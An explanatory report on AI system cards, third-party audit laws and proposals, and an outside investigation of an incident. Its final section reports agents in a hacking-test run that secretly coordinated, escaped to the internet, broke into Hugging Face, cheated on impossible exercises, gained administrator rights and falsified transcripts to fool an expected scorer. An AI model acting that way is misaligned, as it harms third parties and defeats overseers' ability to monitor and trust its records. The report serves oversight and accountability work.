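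Security is a good reason to keep some material private, such as questions that would teach readers how to make a weapon. But companies can apply this reason too broadly. Anthropic and Google both cited security to justify withholding other information, yet both disclosed how they protect their models from theft. Wan and colleagues think companies can disclose these protections with little or no loss of security.

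Incentives also can't explain why companies differ so much. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing the resources behind its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. IBM estimates that its model cost about $10 million, so it probably has fewer valuable secrets than a company at the frontier. Its score shows that full disclosure is possible, but OpenAI or Google might have to reveal more valuable secrets to do the same.

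Another reason is that omissions usually have no consequences. Bank examiners can demand the files behind a model's documentation, but readers of a system card have to take the developer's word for most of it. Health software has been a partial exception, under a federal disclosure rule that ends on December 28. Some outsiders read the cards closely. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's November card, the section on one autonomy risk has the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here". A reviewer can dispute a company's reasoning but can't rerun tests on model versions that only the company has.

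### Does a long card mean a safe model?

A long card is evidence that a developer has run many tests and is willing to let critics see some of the results. This has some value, especially compared with publishing nothing.

A long card is weak evidence that the model is safe. Developers have more to test when a model can do more harm, so the longest cards may well belong to the most dangerous models. A card for a smile detector, for example, doesn't need a section on biological weapons. Some of the length also does little to inform readers. Mowshowitz writes that much of the GPT-6.2 card has to be there "in case something goes wrong" and contains nothing unexpected.

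A model can pass a safety test perfectly and still produce many failures in use. A model that fails on 1% of harmful requests would still refuse all 300 requests in a test about 5% of the time, so a perfect result can't confidently rule out a failure rate just below 1%. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce nearly 10,000 failures. The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, but attackers look for requests that nobody tested.

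The AI Agent Index provides a rough check on whether better documentation goes with fewer problems. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight of the index's safety fields, and Manus had information in just one. Both are among the eight agents with known security incidents or reported concerns, so a buyer can't assume that a product with complete documentation has had no security problems. This doesn't show that documentation is useless, because popular products attract more attackers and researchers, who find more flaws.

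### Making the claims testable

One way to improve the cards is to set a standard for what developers report about each test. In 2025, Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed one, STREAM, for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Developers following it would report which threat a test relates to, how they scored it, how hard they tried to get the model's best performance, and how human experts did on the same test.

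If a developer reports only that its model scored 45% on a biology test and poses no serious risk, readers can do little with the information. If the developer adds that specialists averaged 40%, that the model had one attempt per question and that the company had set its limit at 50% in advance, readers can object that the limit is higher than the specialists' score. They can also ask how the model would do with ten attempts.

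Outside testers also need to report the conditions under which they tested a model. SecureBio tests models for biological risks, and its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several versions of the model with different safeguards, including one with no biological safeguards. In a test about evading screening, an early version without the separate filters rarely refused requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

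The versions with full safeguards refused all of these requests, so a tester with access only to the finished product would have reported a perfect result and missed the weakness in the model itself. That weakness mattered because the model's own refusals are a backup if the filters fail.

*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that evaluation reports include this kind of context under six headings. Evaluators would describe their expertise and track record, what they tested, and when the results would become obsolete. They would say whether they had black-box or white-box access, whether the safeguards were on, and how much time, money and computing power they had. They would also report whether anyone independent had reviewed their methods. Evaluators worried about privacy could publish their backgrounds anonymously and in aggregate.

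SecureBio's public summary already contains some of this information. SecureBio received access on October 26, got the updated launch candidates on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. It therefore had a week with the versions closest to the ones the public would use. That may be enough to repeat a set of prepared tests, but it leaves little time to follow up an unexpected result.

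An audit card would make a rushed or restricted test harder to present as thorough, though it would not give testers more time or better access. This works only if readers can see the card, and *Audit Cards* leaves open who should receive it. A developer could still publish a favorable result in its system card and keep the testing conditions private.

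## State audit laws for frontier AI developers in the United States

Three US states have passed laws requiring large AI developers to publish some safety information that they used to disclose voluntarily. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both require a safety framework that describes how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. Neither law requires an outsider to check whether the company follows its framework. Illinois added that requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The audits begin in 2028 unless Congress overrides them first.

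### From publishing a framework to checking it

The three laws share most of their content. New York aligned its bill with California's a few months after California acted, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. All three require a framework, a transparency report on each new model, and reports to state officials on catastrophic risks and serious incidents, as DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains. In Illinois, a system card can serve as the transparency report if it contains the required information.

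If a developer in California skips a test it promised in its public framework, the state probably won't find out unless an employee reports it, because the test logs are not public and the developer writes its own transparency report. SB 53 protects employees who report such problems, but the RAISE Act does not. Illinois copied California's protections and added an auditor, who can ask for the logs before anyone complains.

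Few Illinois legislators opposed the state's audit bill for frontier AI developers. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

### Who needs an audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The act requires audits only of large frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A lab with no revenue is therefore exempt however capable its models are, as is a high-revenue company whose models all stay under the computing threshold.

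These numbers leave less room for null compliance than New York City's hiring law does. From January 2027, large developers must also file a yearly statement naming their owners and contacts, and the state will publish a list of those that file. Anyone can compare that list with the companies known to sell advanced models. But companies seldom publish their training compute, so a company missing from the list could still be either exempt or in violation.

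The act covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
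- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

A model that discriminates against job applicants or gives bad medical advice to a million people one at a time is outside this definition.

### What the auditor checks

The audit does not cover the whole act. It covers compliance with "the requirements of this Section", which means Section 10, and the drafters wrote "this Act" elsewhere when they meant the entire law. Section 10 contains:

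- the framework and the developer's duty to follow it
- the transparency reports
- the summaries, normally quarterly, of catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of its own models
- the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and the framework
- the rules on redaction

The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours, the whistleblower protections and the yearly filing are in a different section. The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, so the auditor can check whether staff followed those procedures. But the audit would not cover a failure to report an incident to the state unless the framework included a commitment to report it.

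The framework must address ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the measures the developer takes in response, the decision to release a model, and the protection of unreleased models from theft. The developer chooses the thresholds. It must also describe its approach to using third parties to assess risks, and each transparency report must state how far those parties were involved, but the act doesn't require an outside test of any model.

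### Choosing the auditor

A large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports could appear well after the requirement takes effect.

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". It does not need a license. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the audit's results.

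These rules prohibit the most blatant conflicts of interest, but they don't define "financial interest", limit how many years in a row a developer may hire the same firm, or expressly prevent the firm from selling the developer other services. An audit firm could still fear losing next year's contract over an unfavorable report.

Auditors get access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer can require auditors to read the materials on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions are reasonable for details of a model's security, but an auditor without notes will find it hard to defend a finding that the developer disputes.

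Access to evidence also helps only if the evidence exists. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The Illinois act requires companies to describe how they make release decisions, but it doesn't specify which minutes or test logs they must keep.

### Who may read the report

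The audit report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improving compliance
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including the authority of the senior staff responsible
- the names of the people who worked on the audit, and any conflicts of interest
- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed
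- the lead auditor's signature

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer makes the redactions itself, and may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

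No state body has an explicit right under the act to see the full report. The developer sends the redacted version to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and if they request access, the act again grants it "with redactions". One clause exempts any unredacted audit reports that these two offices hold from freedom-of-information requests, but it doesn't entitle them to obtain one. DLA Piper reads the act the same way. The attorney general could presumably demand the full report as evidence in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue.

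If an auditor found that a developer had skipped two of the five security tests in its framework, the developer could redact the names of the tests, and perhaps their number, on cybersecurity grounds. The attorney general would receive the same redacted version as everyone else and would have to decide from it whether to investigate. A bank examiner, by contrast, can demand the validation report from the bank.

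The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, so the evidence should still be available for a later lawsuit. A developer violates the law if it fails to have an audit or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company that just exceeds the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, far less than the maximum fine under the European Union's AI Act.

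### How a developer can pass with a weak framework

Because the developer writes the framework, readers may learn little about its models from a clean audit. For example, two companies might test whether their models can break into a simulated corporate network without human help.

Alder's framework allows release if the model breaks into the network in no more than half of 20 attempts. The model succeeds nine times. The auditor confirms that the test took place before release, that the count is correct and that the responsible executive signed the form. Alder passes the audit because it followed its own framework, and it releases the model.

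Birch's framework allows no more than one success in 20. Birch's model never succeeds, but the company releases it two days before the safety committee signs the required approval, so the auditor reports a deviation. A reader comparing the two audits would probably think Alder was the safer company.

A safety test would measure how the model performs when a skilled tester tries to get the most out of it, and assess what an attacker could do with that ability. A compliance audit is still useful, because a good framework has no effect if staff ignore it, and Birch's early release could have been serious with a different model. But auditors in Illinois do not have to judge whether half is an acceptable limit, and even their recommendations concern "policies and processes for ensuring compliance".

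The act also gives companies a reason to promise less. Since breaking its own framework can cost a company $1 million, a lawyer might advise Birch to replace "the committee will approve each release" with "the committee will normally review major releases". Illinois discourages this by requiring developers to publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Critics could then point out the weaker wording, but the state could not reject the change on those grounds.

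### Proposals to license evaluators in California and Virginia

Other state proposals focus on who is qualified to evaluate. California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and a certified developer would have a legal advantage if sued over injury or damage its model caused. Illinois instead threatens to penalize developers that avoid outside review. Under SB 813, developers might seek the certifier with the easiest test, since the legal protection would be the same.

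AB 1405, a California bill by assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a public register of AI auditors, with standards of conduct and a way to report misconduct. A register would let buyers and regulators see who was auditing AI and whether anyone had complained about them, but it would not require any developer to have an audit.

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require audits of frontier AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Neither California bill had created such a requirement by then. Virginia has enacted a more cautious measure, SB 384, which directs state officials to study the feasibility and effects of a system of licensed private evaluators, usually called independent verification organizations, but does not yet license any.

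### The federal proposals

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would require large frontier developers to hire a verification organization licensed by the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. These organizations would assess adequacy as well as compliance with the law, which goes beyond the audit in Illinois.

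On July 23, the same two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), which classifies companies by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent, would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safety measures are adequate. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also distinguishes the compliance check for large developers from the review of adequacy for the largest.

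Under this bill, a verifier could fault Alder's limit of one success in two. The verifier would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to describe any restrictions on its access. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license the verifiers and could read their full reports on request. The under secretary could also revoke a verifier's license if models it had approved proved to have inadequate protections.

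The bill would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, including one the developer uses only internally. A verifier that finds such a risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing and then go to federal court in Washington.

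Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own, which Politico published in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and that developers could pay them if the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. A judge in Washington would decide whether to halt the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

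| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, large developers | FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government approval of evaluators | None | None for the yearly audit | License | Registration |
| What they evaluate | Compliance with Section 10 | Compliance with the framework | Adequacy of safety measures, besides the yearly audit | The developer and its models |
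| How often | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months | Periodically |
| Who could block a model | Nobody, under this act | Secretary of commerce | Secretary of commerce | A judge |

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Anthropic calls the proposals "sensible policies" but has promised to revise the draft after the backlash from safety advocates. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the result because the law would regulate the company.

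Some of the criticism of its draft concerned the high bar for blocking a model, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act uses the same thresholds. It also makes its emergency order the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so part of Hashim's objection may apply to it too. The larger differences are that the FRONTIER Act would license the most important evaluators and let an official act before a judge has ruled. Acting before a ruling is faster in an emergency, but it also gives a political appointee a power that could be used against a company for other reasons, which is the best argument for involving a judge early.

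The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets. Congress could therefore override the Illinois audit requirement before the first audit takes place.

Passage of the federal FRONTIER Act isn't imminent. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the bill taken up in committee in September, with added rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, none of the AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor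 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Evidence from pollution audits in Gujarat

In Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses its auditor or verifier. The best evidence on what happens when a company hires and pays its own auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required heavily polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in a randomized trial, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

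The trial covered 473 plants over two years. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers changed several things together:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the re-checks earned more.

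Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate air pollution. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' false readings were just below the limit.

Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements and reported more truthfully under the new one, which is good evidence that the incentives mattered, not only the honesty or skill of particular firms. Plants with reformed audits also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

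A ban on paying auditors by results, like the one in Illinois, would not have removed the main problem in Gujarat. Even without a bonus for good readings, an auditor there had a reason to report them if it expected to lose the customer over a strict report. Illinois auditors will face the same temptation.

Other parts of the trial are harder to apply to AI. Particulates have a legal limit, and a second technician can measure the same chimney soon after the first. A second auditor could similarly check a random sample of the factual questions in a compliance audit, such as whether a test took place before a release. But whether a framework gives adequate protection is a matter of judgment. Two honest experts may disagree about it, so a disagreement would not show that either had lied.

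The market is also much smaller than Gujarat's, which had hundreds of plants and many auditors. Only a few companies are likely to meet the thresholds for a large frontier developer. Even with just three qualified auditors, random assignment would prevent a developer from choosing the most lenient. But if the assignment changed every year, each auditor would soon know the secrets of several competitors and would have to spend months learning about each new client. Random assignments lasting three years would reduce both problems.

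Central payment would be easier to copy. Illinois already plans to charge large developers a share of the cost of running the act, and it could collect audit fees in the same way. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate assessment findings", and would require developers and verifiers to keep their supporting materials for at least five years. The Illinois act requires the developer to keep the report but does not specify how long the auditor must keep its working papers. Without those papers, a re-check would have to start from the beginning.

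The trial introduced random assignment, re-checks and changes to pay together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. It also took place where the regulator could order a plant to close. More honest audits may do less to change behavior in Illinois than they did there, because the Illinois regulator sees a redacted report and the first penalty is at most $1 million.

### Cost, scarce auditors and missing standards

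Industry critics object to the burden of audits. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes one who complained of an "aggressive auditing regime" in the Great American AI Act draft. Senior engineers' time and the risk that an outsider leaks a valuable secret are more serious burdens than the fee, which is small for companies of this size. A hypothetical $2 million audit would be 0.4% of revenue for the smallest company that the Illinois law covers, and far less for the biggest.

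State audit requirements could come to duplicate one another. Levi and colleagues see SB 315 as part of an emerging patchwork of state laws, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as substantially harmonized and a de facto national standard. The second description is closer for now, because only Illinois requires an audit, but the first would fit if ten states each required their own. To avoid duplication at the federal level, the Illinois agency can designate equivalent federal rules, and a developer that follows them complies with the state act to the same extent. Those federal rules would have to include audits of incident reporting, even though Illinois leaves incident reporting out of its own audit.

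Qualified auditors are scarce because the people who understand frontier models best mostly work, or used to work, for the companies that build them. An audit firm staffed by a developer's former employees may have the expertise but be too sympathetic to the developer. Illinois requires the audit report to disclose such conflicts but does not set a waiting period before former employees can audit the developer. The FRONTIER Act allows for the shortage by delaying its verification duty until one year after the government licenses the first verifier with capacity to take on work. It also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, except those for willful misconduct. This protection should attract more firms, but it removes one of the usual penalties for careless work, leaving the threat of losing the license as the main deterrent.

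It's unclear who would carry out that threat. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the bill does little to establish the office that would run the system. The bill creates the post of under secretary in its definitions, then gives the new official 180 days to write the rules for frameworks and verifiers.

The strongest objection is the lack of settled standards. Financial auditors can compare a company's accounts with detailed rules that took decades to develop. No comparable rules are generally accepted for frontier AI, although proposals such as AI Assurance Levels would grade audits by how much confidence they justify. Under the FRONTIER Act's test, a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier values the benefits at $100 billion and the damage from the worst accident at $5 trillion. The model passes if the accident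 has a 1% chance of happening, because the expected loss is $50 billion, but fails if the chance is 3%, because the expected loss is then $150 billion. Nobody can reliably tell 1% from 3% for an event that has never occurred, so a verifier could defend either verdict.

Fathom, a group that supports the bill, replies that perfect rules would soon be out of date, and that competing verifiers can improve their methods while the government removes those whose work fails. Competition could produce better tests, but it could also produce easier ones, because the developer picks the verifier and a catastrophe that exposes a bad verifier may come years later or never. Fathom's argument would be much stronger if the government assigned the verifiers. The lack of standards is less of a problem for compliance audits, because the framework supplies the standard. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)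 describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point while the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

An audit may also convince people that a model is safe when nobody outside the company has tested it. This has already begun to happen with SB 315. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) says the law forces companies to prove that their systems are safe before release, but it does not. DLA Piper describes the details accurately, but its headline refers to audits "of AI models", although the auditor examines the developer's compliance and does not have to run a model.

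The audit is worth keeping even if headlines about it are misleading, because without it the public would have only the developer's word that it follows its framework. Illinois could easily reduce the confusion by requiring each published summary to begin by stating whether anyone outside the company tested the model, and whether the auditor judged the framework adequate or only checked that the company had followed it.

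## The outside investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The audits that Illinois requires do not begin until 2028. For now, independent researchers can study an American AI developer's internal records only with the developer's permission. OpenAI gave permission in July 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages on an improvised message board, and some reached the internet. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which ended on July 13. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended and were looking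 for ways to cheat. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, then examined the agents' behavior. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on August 26.

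### The terms

Wijk and colleagues describe their working conditions in detail, much as *Audit Cards* recommends:

- **Investigators:** two people from METR and one from Redwood
- **Time:** six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, after an original plan of two days
- **Period covered:** June 26 to July 13, as set by OpenAI
- **Payment:** no fee, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000
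- **Access:** data that OpenAI supplied, and conversations with nine of its researchers
- **Publication:** OpenAI could redact any non-public information, except a general description of the scope and terms

The two sides agreed on seven questions for the investigators to answer. Six were about the models: which ones took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the incident.

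The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the exercises are impossible to solve in the intended way, and an agent with an impossible exercise tends to search widely for a way to cheat. OpenAI's figures support this. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

The investigators could not use the main model involved, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it kept outside investigators from running some useful experiments, such as giving the model a solvable exercise to see whether it would still join an attack.

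OpenAI sent back redactions three times. The investigators' private report quoted the agents' written reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 direct quotations, so some of the others appear as paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers can use this to decide whether to worry about the gaps, though they have to trust the investigators' judgment of what was important.

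These terms were better than some earlier ones. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for the open model gpt-oss-120b, a nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its post to OpenAI for "review and approval".

### What was out of scope

The agreement excluded most questions about OpenAI's own conduct, along with several about its models:

- the earlier incidents during training, which began in May
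- the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after July 13
- whether the agents used the same message board to attack anyone else
- the extent of the security breach
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how well OpenAI investigated the incident, and whether its planned fixes would work
- how the behavior arose in training
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
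- whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern

METR itself thought an investigation should cover the last three topics. The day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI, it published a proposal for investigators to ask what "motives" drove an agent's misbehavior and how training and deployment had produced them, The Decoder reports. The agreed questions covered the motives but not how they arose.

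Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, later cited a Reuters report relevant to the question about a wider pattern. The report linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

### What the return visits changed

The investigators worked from two sets of records. One was a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. The investigators did not have most of the transcripts at first.

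| Visit | Transcripts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, later about 285 | No confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | Evidence that most of the relevant activity was missing |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | A fuller order of events, and the discovery that agents had falsified parts of transcripts |

OpenAI had picked the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much this selection missed, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could identify which agent wrote the message for only three of them. OpenAI searched more carefully and identified the agent for six of the 15. It then did the same with about 300 messages and identified the agent for a quarter of them.

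OpenAI responded with nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time it used a simple search for agents that had used the message board, similar to one the investigators had proposed. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of six more.

This is strong evidence that few of the agents involved were missing. If missing agents had written 10% of the messages, a random sample of 100 would include one or none of theirs only about once in 3,000 tries. If they had written 5%, it would happen about once in 27. The test also offers some protection against a company that withholds awkward transcripts, because the messages those agents wrote would still be on the board. The test would not reveal anything missing from both sets of records, and OpenAI supplied both.

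If the investigation had ended on July 31 as planned, the report would have been based on less than a quarter of the transcripts, and the investigators would not have known that agents had falsified some of them. Until the third visit, the investigators also thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a joint project, but it usually referred to an agent that gave assignments to many other agents.

### Transcripts the agents had falsified

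The agents wrongly expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. Many therefore tried to make the transcripts look innocent, and some developed a way to make it appear that they had run a different command. At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain false entries of this kind. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST".

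All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests like this one. But 96 is a minimum, because the automated search missed at least one case they already knew about, and a skillful falsification would be harder to find.

A log is evidence only if the system it describes cannot alter it. This was rarely a concern with the credit and welfare models in earlier sections, because a program that calculates a score cannot rewrite the file where the score is saved. An agent that can run commands on a computer may be able to alter its own logs, and in this incident many agents also had a reason to do so.

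Storing the log out of the agents' reach solves only part of the problem. Some agents edited log files they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded separately. The investigators found no case in which an agent changed a transcript after it was recorded. The transcripts contained false entries because the agents had tampered with the output before it was recorded.

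The agents' written reasoning was more useful, since they seemed uninterested in disguising it and often stated what they were trying to fake. This openness was fortunate for the investigators but isn't a safeguard, because an agent that expected someone to read its reasoning might write something else.

The message board had a similar weakness. By July 19, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it, and OpenAI copied the board the next day. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or changed messages but could not rule it out.

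Records kept by another organization can help check the transcripts. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents' access on July 13, and the transcripts show the same date. This check is imperfect because the agents had also been inside Hugging Face's systems, but to defeat it they would have had to falsify both companies' records consistently.

### Using AI to read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts contained millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading full-time would need more than 30 years to finish all 1,300. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, and checked what they could by hand.

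The model used to analyze the transcripts made serious mistakes. It overlooked a large amount of data for one draft chart, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* quotes one researcher's joke that the process was a "slop-vestigation". The model also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than three people could check. The investigators ran 12 searches across all the transcripts, including one for evasion of security checks, and had no time to read much of the analysis from three of the searches.

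GPT-5.6 Sol also had something of a conflict of interest, since about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have if it had. A model from another company would have been a better choice for reading at least some of the transcripts, although OpenAI might have refused to show them to a competitor's product.

These problems affect some findings more than others. The message count is fairly reliable because simple programs can produce it. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is weaker because it depends on the model's ability to detect deception. The model had failed to describe deception properly at least once.

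### What each report disclosed

OpenAI published a technical report and a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day as the outside report. OpenAI had read the investigators' drafts and used some of their work. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their investigation.

OpenAI disclosed more about its own failures than the investigators could. In its technical report, OpenAI writes that in late May an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and an improvised message board, but advised that stopping the run was not required. After an outage on July 4, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. It rebuilt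 the service and resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand the message board's importance at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

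| Subject | METR and Redwood | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs before July | Largely out of scope | Described from May onward |
| Causes in training | Out of scope | Cheating and serious unauthorized communication increased during one training run |
| Main motive for the attack | To learn how the scorer worked | To find solutions (technical report); also to satisfy the scorer (blog post) |
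| Falsified records | At least 96 transcripts | No observed attempt affected the logs its graders or monitors see |
| Intrusion into OpenAI's systems after July 13 | Out of scope | Described |
| Changes to prevent a repeat | Out of scope | Better security, monitoring, training and incident response |

The two accounts of falsified records seem to conflict, but both may be true if OpenAI means only that no agent changed a log after it was recorded, or if its statement covers different runs. Still, someone who read only OpenAI's report would probably conclude that the logs were reliable, while the investigators found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them.

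OpenAI also makes reassuring claims that the outside team did not test. It says that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged much of the activity. Both claims may be true, but OpenAI ran these checks after it knew what to look for. It had the security firm CrowdStrike validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, so it was not an independent third party.

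The June 27 decision most needed outside review. OpenAI has disclosed what its staff advised, but not what evidence they had, whom they consulted or what would have made them stop the run. Without this information, outsiders can't judge whether the decision was reasonable at the time.

### The wish to be invited back

In a footnote, the investigators write that METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies. While working on the report, they were aware that they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They say this "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redacting, but that they stand by their substantive conclusions.

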